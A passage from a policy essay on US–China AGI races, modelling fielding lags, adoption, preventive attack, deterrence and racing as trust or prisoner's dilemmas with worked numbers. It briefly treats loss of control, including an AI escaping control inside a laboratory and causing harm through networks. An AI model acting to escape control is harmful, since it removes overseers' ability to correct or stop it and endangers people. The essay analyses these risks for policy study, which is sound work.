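In the formula, cutting the leader's own lag by a month increases its advantage in the field by the same amount as adding a month to its lead in AI. In the earlier example, faster budgeting alone cut a 60-month programme to 42 months. If the rival still needed 60, the leader's advantage in the field would rise from nine months to 27. To get the same result from research alone, the leader would have to triple its lead over the rival's laboratories.

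This supports Ding and Scharre's view that countries should compete more to adopt AI than to invent it. A July 2026 paper from RAND likewise divides competition in AI into five races: building AGI, gaining military power from AI, adopting it throughout the economy, dominating the global market and managing the risks. A country can lead in one and trail in another.

A lead in adoption may also be safer to pursue, because a country can shorten its budget process without building a more dangerous model. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, sharply distinguishes the familiar military competition from the race to superintelligence. It advises winning the first without causing a disaster in the second.

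But racing to adopt AI is also dangerous. In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Scharre argued that falling behind in AI was less dangerous for each country than the belief in a race, which he worried would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. For example, the easiest way to shorten *L* is to skip testing.

### Most wars have limited aims

Another objection is that even a large military advantage often fails to produce the political result a government wants. Weisiger points out that a lack of military strength was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. Nuclear powers have also often struggled against enemies without nuclear weapons. AGI might make an occupation harder, because people who suspected that every friendly message was machine-made propaganda could become more hostile.

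This is a strong objection to the idea that AGI would let its owner settle every dispute. It is weaker against the racing argument, which mainly concerns a rare war for very high stakes. A war over Taiwan could have limited aims and still change the balance of power in Asia. Governments also prepare for wars they don't expect, because losing one could do so much harm.

A commenter on the essay *National security is not international security* agrees that better technology has rarely been necessary or sufficient for victory, but notes that "rarely" is not "never". If AGI might put one side the equivalent of centuries ahead, the commenter doesn't see how to prepare for that without also trying to be first.

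### The temptation to strike first

A rival also has most reason to attack during the fielding lag. Once the leader has AGI but hasn't yet turned it into weapons, the rival may see a last chance to act. Aschenbrenner expects "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters" before their owner gains a physical advantage. Mueller's list of possible methods includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, and a government could hope to deny carrying out some of these.

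A long integration delay gives a rival more time to attack, but also more time to try alternatives. If the leader needs 60 months to integrate its AI and the rival discovers the project in month 6, the rival has 54 months to attack, steal the model, build defences or negotiate. Having other options puts it under less pressure to attack immediately. The delay is most dangerous if the rival is sure that it can't catch up but still thinks an attack would work.

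Leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than the actual speed of integration. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) examines when AGI might tempt states into preventive war, and the newsletter Import AI summarises its answer as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a milder effect in a series of policy exercises, where participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the US government's usual procedures.

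A rival may also find it hard to tell how far integration has gone. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but not whether an army has learned to use the model inside it. Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge one another. A long period of integration after AGI would create the same danger.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which each state would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage the project. Slow integration makes this easier by giving rivals more time to act, but it also makes it harder to say when an attack would be justified. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing the threat of attack with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

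In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also choose resilience. They think expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself a serious danger to the United States. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This advice makes sense when nobody knows how long fielding will take, because good defences help whether AGI reaches the battlefield in six months or six years.

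### Why the case for racing is also a case against it

Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premises for the sake of argument and reach the opposite conclusion. If superhuman AI would give a decisive advantage, three dangers follow. Rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Losing control of the AI would be catastrophic, because by assumption it could defeat the world's armies. And the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and voters.

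They add that a decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress, because slower progress would let other states keep up. Very fast progress also leaves the least time to learn how to control the AI. They base their view of slower progress partly on Ding and Dafoe's work on diffusion.

They then model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Restraint is the better choice if

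$$10q > 2q + 1(1-q)$$

which is true whenever *q* is more than about 11%. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still be good enough. The result depends on the payoffs, though. If racing alone were worth 15 instead of 2, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out more generally when that happens. Being first is worth *A*, being second is worth *B*, and rushing by either side costs both of them *c* in added risk. A cautious country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating one that rushes. Both countries will rush if

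$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

If the left side is smaller than *c*, restraint is stable as long as each country trusts the other to keep to it. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10. The left side is 12, so both rush. If the country in second place is good at adoption, *B* might rise to 60. The left side then falls to 8, and restraint becomes possible.

Delay has less effect when it is equal for both countries. If waiting longer for the benefits made both *A* and *B* worth 10% less, the left side would be 10.8, and both countries would still rush. A 20% reduction would lower it to 9.6, just enough to make restraint possible. The model's payoffs combine development and adoption, a limitation Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models while China concentrates on using them widely.

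### Racing in case integration turns out to be easy

A supporter of racing can accept all of this and still argue that some weapons need little integration. Cyberattacks are the most plausible example. The argument then depends on how likely a decisive weapon of this kind is.

In the version of the example where *B* is 60, being first is worth 40 more than being second. A 10% chance that AGI yields a wonder weapon, which would raise that difference to 600, brings the average difference to 96 and raises the left side of the inequality from 8 to 19.2. Both countries should then rush again, even though there is a 90% chance that no such weapon exists.

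But the risk would probably rise too. If a wonder weapon is possible, a rival has more reason to attack and a loss of control would do more harm. If *c* were 150 in that case and 10 otherwise, its average would be 24, and restraint would be possible. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the main point of disagreement. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States can manage the dangers if it has a big enough lead, while Katzke and Futerman think the dangers grow with the prize.

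Root (2026) finds much the same tension in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the United States and China in a series of games. In the simplest game, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse, while shared dangers, such as the spread of AGI to others or a failure to control it, can give the countries a reason to cooperate.

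### Time for safety work and agreements

Slow integration would give governments several more years to reduce only some of the risks from AI. Testers, for example, would have more time to find faults in an AI-guided weapon before troops relied on it. The delay would not provide extra time to deal with an AI that escaped control inside the laboratory, because such an AI could do harm through computer networks long before any army had finished training its troops to use AI.

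The delay could still help indirectly if it made governments less afraid of coming second. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance that building superhuman AI would end in disaster, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If a Chinese success would be just as disastrous, going ahead is the smaller risk. But if slow integration meant that a Chinese success would be disastrous only half the time, the risk of waiting would fall to 10%, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.

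An agreement to limit AGI would probably be easier to verify before anyone had built it. Katzke and Futerman think that an AGI project would need huge data centres, which satellites can see, and that inspectors could tell it apart from most civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, explain that verification gets harder once AI is part of ordinary military and civilian life, because checking how a country uses it then means looking into its military and economic secrets. The fielding lag may therefore be a good time to negotiate limits on particular weapons, but a poor time to start negotiating about AGI itself.

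In late 2026, leaders of the AI industry began to discuss limits on the pace of frontier AI. If such limits slowed American and Chinese laboratories equally, *G* would stay the same, and both militaries would have more time to test and learn to use the models they already had. If the limits slowed only American laboratories by six months, a nine-month lead would shrink to three. With equal fielding lags, the lead in the field would also shrink to three months, so slow integration wouldn't protect it from a one-sided pause.

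Faster adoption could more than make up for the time lost to a pause. If the United States cut its adoption lag to 42 months while China's stayed at 60, it could pause for six months and still have a 21-month advantage in the field. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to race, also wants it to be able to use about six months of its lead for safety work at a critical moment, and faster adoption would make that easier.
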